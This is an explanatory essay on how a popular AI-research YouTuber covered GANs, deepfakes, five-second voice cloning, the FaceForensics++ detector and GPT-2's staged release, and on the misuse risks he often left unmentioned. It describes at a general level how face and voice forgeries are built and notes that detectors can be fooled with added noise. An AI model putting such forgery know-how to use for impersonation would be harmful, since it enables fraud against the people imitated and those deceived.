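Training uses the same kind of penalty as the reward model for human preferences. If the discriminator gives an image a probability D of being real, its penalty is −ln(D) when the image is real and −ln(1 − D) when it is fake. A discriminator that gives a photograph 0.9 and a generated face 0.2 therefore has low penalties of 0.11 and 0.22. The generator's penalty for that face is −ln(0.2), or 1.61, and it can reduce this only by making faces that the discriminator rates more highly. The training algorithm calculates how to adjust the generator's settings by tracing the rating back through the discriminator to each pixel, and from there to the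 settings. If a later face gets 0.5, the generator's penalty falls to 0.69 and the discriminator's penalty for a generated face rises to the same figure.

The two networks train in turn. Once the discriminator learns to detect fakes by their mismatched eyes, for example, the generator has to learn to produce matching ones, and the discriminator then has to detect subtler flaws. In theory this ends when the discriminator does no better than chance, but in practice the training can become unstable, or the generator can get stuck making a few similar images.

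Afterwards, engineers usually keep only the generator. Its possible inputs form a "latent space", in which neighbouring points produce similar faces. In his 2021 episode on ageing celebrities, transcribed on Hugging Face, Zsolnai-Fehér described editing a face as a walk through this space. The hard part is finding a path that changes only the age.

A deepfake detector does much the same job as a discriminator, but researchers usually train it on existing fakes. They show it labelled real and manipulated videos, and it learns which traces distinguish them. The software that made the fakes doesn't learn from the detector's answers. But anyone with a copy of the detector can use it to train a better deepfake generator, so publishing a good detector carries some risk.

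### Faces and voices

Zsolnai-Fehér explained GANs in his 2019 episode on HoloGAN, *Can an AI Learn The Concept of Pose And Appearance?*, transcribed on Hugging Face. He said people sometimes have to look very closely to tell GAN images from real photographs. With earlier systems, a user who wanted a particular face had to generate hundreds and hope one matched, and systems that gave some control over appearance did not let the user choose the pose. HoloGAN rotates a three-dimensional representation before projecting it into a flat image, so it can turn a face or a car around even though nobody labelled the poses in its training photographs.

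He presented this as a gain in artistic control and expected later papers to remove the flicker still visible when objects turned. He didn't mention misuse. The omission is easy to defend because HoloGAN generates fictional faces, which are of little use for impersonating a particular person, though people can still use them in fake online profiles.

The same silence is harder to defend in another 2019 episode, *Google's AI Clones Your Voice After Listening for 5 Seconds!* The system he described has three parts. An encoder, trained once on thousands of speakers, condenses a five-second recording into a compact description of the voice. A synthesizer combines that description with any text to produce a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is over time. A third network, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into sound. The cloned voice can pronounce consonants that never occurred in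 the recording.

Zsolnai-Fehér began by pointing out that anyone who wanted to clone his voice could already use the hours of recordings on YouTube. He ended by saying that "we can clone each other's voice" from five seconds of speech, followed by his usual "What a time to be alive". In between, he explained the method and how the researchers measured naturalness and similarity, but said nothing about fraud or consent.

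*Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* warns in its introduction that people could use voice cloning to impersonate someone without permission. The researchers also tested whether software could tell the cloned speech from real speech. The test relies on speaker verification, a part of the paper that Zsolnai-Fehér told viewers to read for themselves.

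The drop to five seconds exposes almost anyone to misuse, because a voicemail greeting is long enough, while hours of clean recordings exist mainly for public figures. The tool was also easy to get, because the episode's description linked to a free version by Corentin Jemine. That version had more than 6,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by September 2019, according to Synced (2019). The description cautioned only that this unofficial version might differ from the published method.

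OpenAI was later more guarded with Voice Engine, its own system for cloning a voice from 15 seconds of speech. The Decoder reported that the company was cautious about a wider release because of the potential for abuse.

In a 2019 episode on game physics, Zsolnai-Fehér mentioned in passing that deepfakes are hard to evaluate because researchers have to recruit people and measure how often they believe the forged videos. A high rate is a sign of good work in a graphics paper, but it also means a fraudster is more likely to succeed, which helps explain the difference in emphasis.

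It is unclear whether he gave a warning when he returned to voice cloning in 2022 or in that year's *Google's Video AI: Outrageously Good!*, which Hugging Face also lists. No later episode on video generators or deepfakes has been found that would show whether his approach changed.

### The detector episode

He was much more direct in *DeepFake Detector AIs Are Good Too!*, a 2019 episode on the paper *FaceForensics++*. He recalled Face2Face, a system he had covered in 2016 that transfers one person's facial movements to a video of another. He said such forgeries had become easier and cheaper to make than ever, and that there was almost certainly enough footage to forge videos of the most valuable targets. He then showed real and fake clips and asked viewers to guess which were fake.

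The researchers had collected original videos along with versions manipulated by several methods, and used them to train and test detectors. They also asked 204 people to judge the material. Zsolnai-Fehér pointed out that compression, which nearly all online video undergoes, leaves blemishes that hide the traces of forgery from both people and software. He also noted that people did badly, in some cases about as badly as if they had guessed at random. Compression made most fakes harder for them to spot, but it made those produced by Neural Textures, the method that fooled them best, easier to spot.

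Nerdist's *This Deepfake Detector May Be Critical for Deciding What’s Real Online*, an article about the episode, gives overall scores for people and the detector. People scored about 69% on uncompressed video and 59% on low-quality video, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector scored over 99% and 81%, respectively. The human scores are more likely the share of correct answers than, as Nerdist takes them to be, the share of people who could spot a deepfake.

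Zsolnai-Fehér said the detector "practically eats compressed deep-fakes for breakfast". That is generous for a system that gets almost one in five low-quality cases wrong. On a large platform where fakes are rare, most of its flags would be wrong. Suppose that 1,000 of a million uploaded clips are fake and that the detector is right 81% of the time on both real and fake clips. It catches 810 fakes but also flags 189,810 genuine clips, so fewer than one flag in 200 is correct. Even at 99% accuracy, only about 9% of the flags would be correct. A detector like this can help an investigator who already has a reason to doubt a clip, but it can't safely remove videos by itself.

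The researchers worried about individual victims, but they also wrote in the paper that manipulated video could spread false information and, even at best, would erode trust in digital content. Zsolnai-Fehér conveyed the threat to prominent people but said little about the loss of trust.

### Awareness as a defence

He ended the episode by saying that he shows such work because it is "of utmost importance" to let people know that these techniques exist. He had given his talks in Brussels and at the NATO conference for the same reason. Nerdist assumed that "these techniques" meant the detectors. His wording allows that, but his argument makes more sense if he also meant the forgeries.

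The experiment he had just described counts against this argument. Its participants knew that some of what they saw was fake, because they had been asked to judge what was real, and they still got about 40% of the low-quality cases wrong. Knowing about deepfakes evidently doesn't enable people to recognise them. Matt Groh, who ran a public test online, gave a more encouraging result in Scientific American's *Are You Better Than a Machine at Spotting a Deepfake?*: people were pretty good at picking out the fake when they saw two videos side by side. Outside a test, however, viewers seldom have the genuine video for comparison.

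Knowing about deepfakes is more useful when people can check a message some other way. An employee who knows that five seconds of audio is enough to copy his manager's voice can hang up and call her back on a number he trusts, even if the voice sounded right. The voice-cloning episode told viewers how little audio is needed, and it could have added a sentence about calling back.

Awareness also makes real footage easier to deny. Once everyone knows video can be forged, a politician caught on camera can claim the recording is fake, and people who want to believe him have a reason to. Informed viewers can also do little about how a fake spreads. In WGBH's *How AI Deepfakes Are Really Made*, the digital forensics expert Hany Farid describes disinformation as a matter of creation, distribution and amplification. Platforms have far more control over distribution and amplification than viewers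 do.

Much therefore depends on detection, which has struggled to keep up with new fakes. According to Scientific American, forgers soon began adding faint noise to their videos, invisible to people but designed to mislead a detector's neural network. Older detectors looked for signs of edited camera footage, such as mismatches between neighbouring pixels. Later fakes, generated entirely by AI, lack those signs because they contain no camera footage. In *New Research in Detecting AI-Generated Videos*, Schneier (2024) described new tools from Drexel University that instead learn which pixel patterns are unusual, and he expected the arms race to continue. Researchers were still finding ways to detect new fakes in 2024, but they needed to see each new kind before they could train a detector for it.

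By Zsolnai-Fehér's First Law of Papers, both detectors and forgeries will be better two more papers down the line. He was right to call for awareness, though it is probably more useful as a habit of checking than as a skill at spotting fakes. He raised that awareness unevenly in his own episodes, warning viewers when the paper was about detection but not when it was about voice cloning.

### GPT-2 and the case for holding back

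Developers can also limit misuse by restricting access, as OpenAI did with the language model GPT-2. When it announced the model in February 2019, it withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam. It then released larger versions over several months, so that it had time to watch for abuse before each release.

Zsolnai-Fehér's *OpenAI's GPT-2 Is Now Available* covered the version with about 750 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. He gave the model the opening of one of his own scripts, and it continued with a history of Eastern Europe. He then tested its knowledge with the start of a sentence defining wavelet turbulence, a method for adding detail to smoke simulations. The model wrote that this was "not at all what we are talking about", and he joked that it had been caught cheating.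 It then wrote a coherent passage about simulating fluids, which stunned him.

He called the model "mad fun" and urged viewers to try it. So many did that they overloaded the website, as he mentioned in a later episode. He also said that this version was half the size of the full one, which he expected to be even better. He didn't say that OpenAI was deliberately holding back the full model because it was worried about the same fluent writing he admired. The description linked to OpenAI's post about the staged release, and he may have discussed the decision when OpenAI first announced it.

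OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This may mean that the fears were exaggerated, that the gradual release worked, or that GPT-2 wrote too poorly to be much use to a propagandist. The outcome alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but it makes Zsolnai-Fehér's relaxed tone look more reasonable than a wave of fake news would have.

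By April 2026 he had begun to discuss such decisions, and his episode on Claude Mythos Preview covered why Anthropic had restricted access. He complained that outsiders couldn't check the company's claims. That complaint is fair, because restricting access to keep criminals from using a dangerous model also excludes most of the people who could test whether it is as dangerous as the company says.
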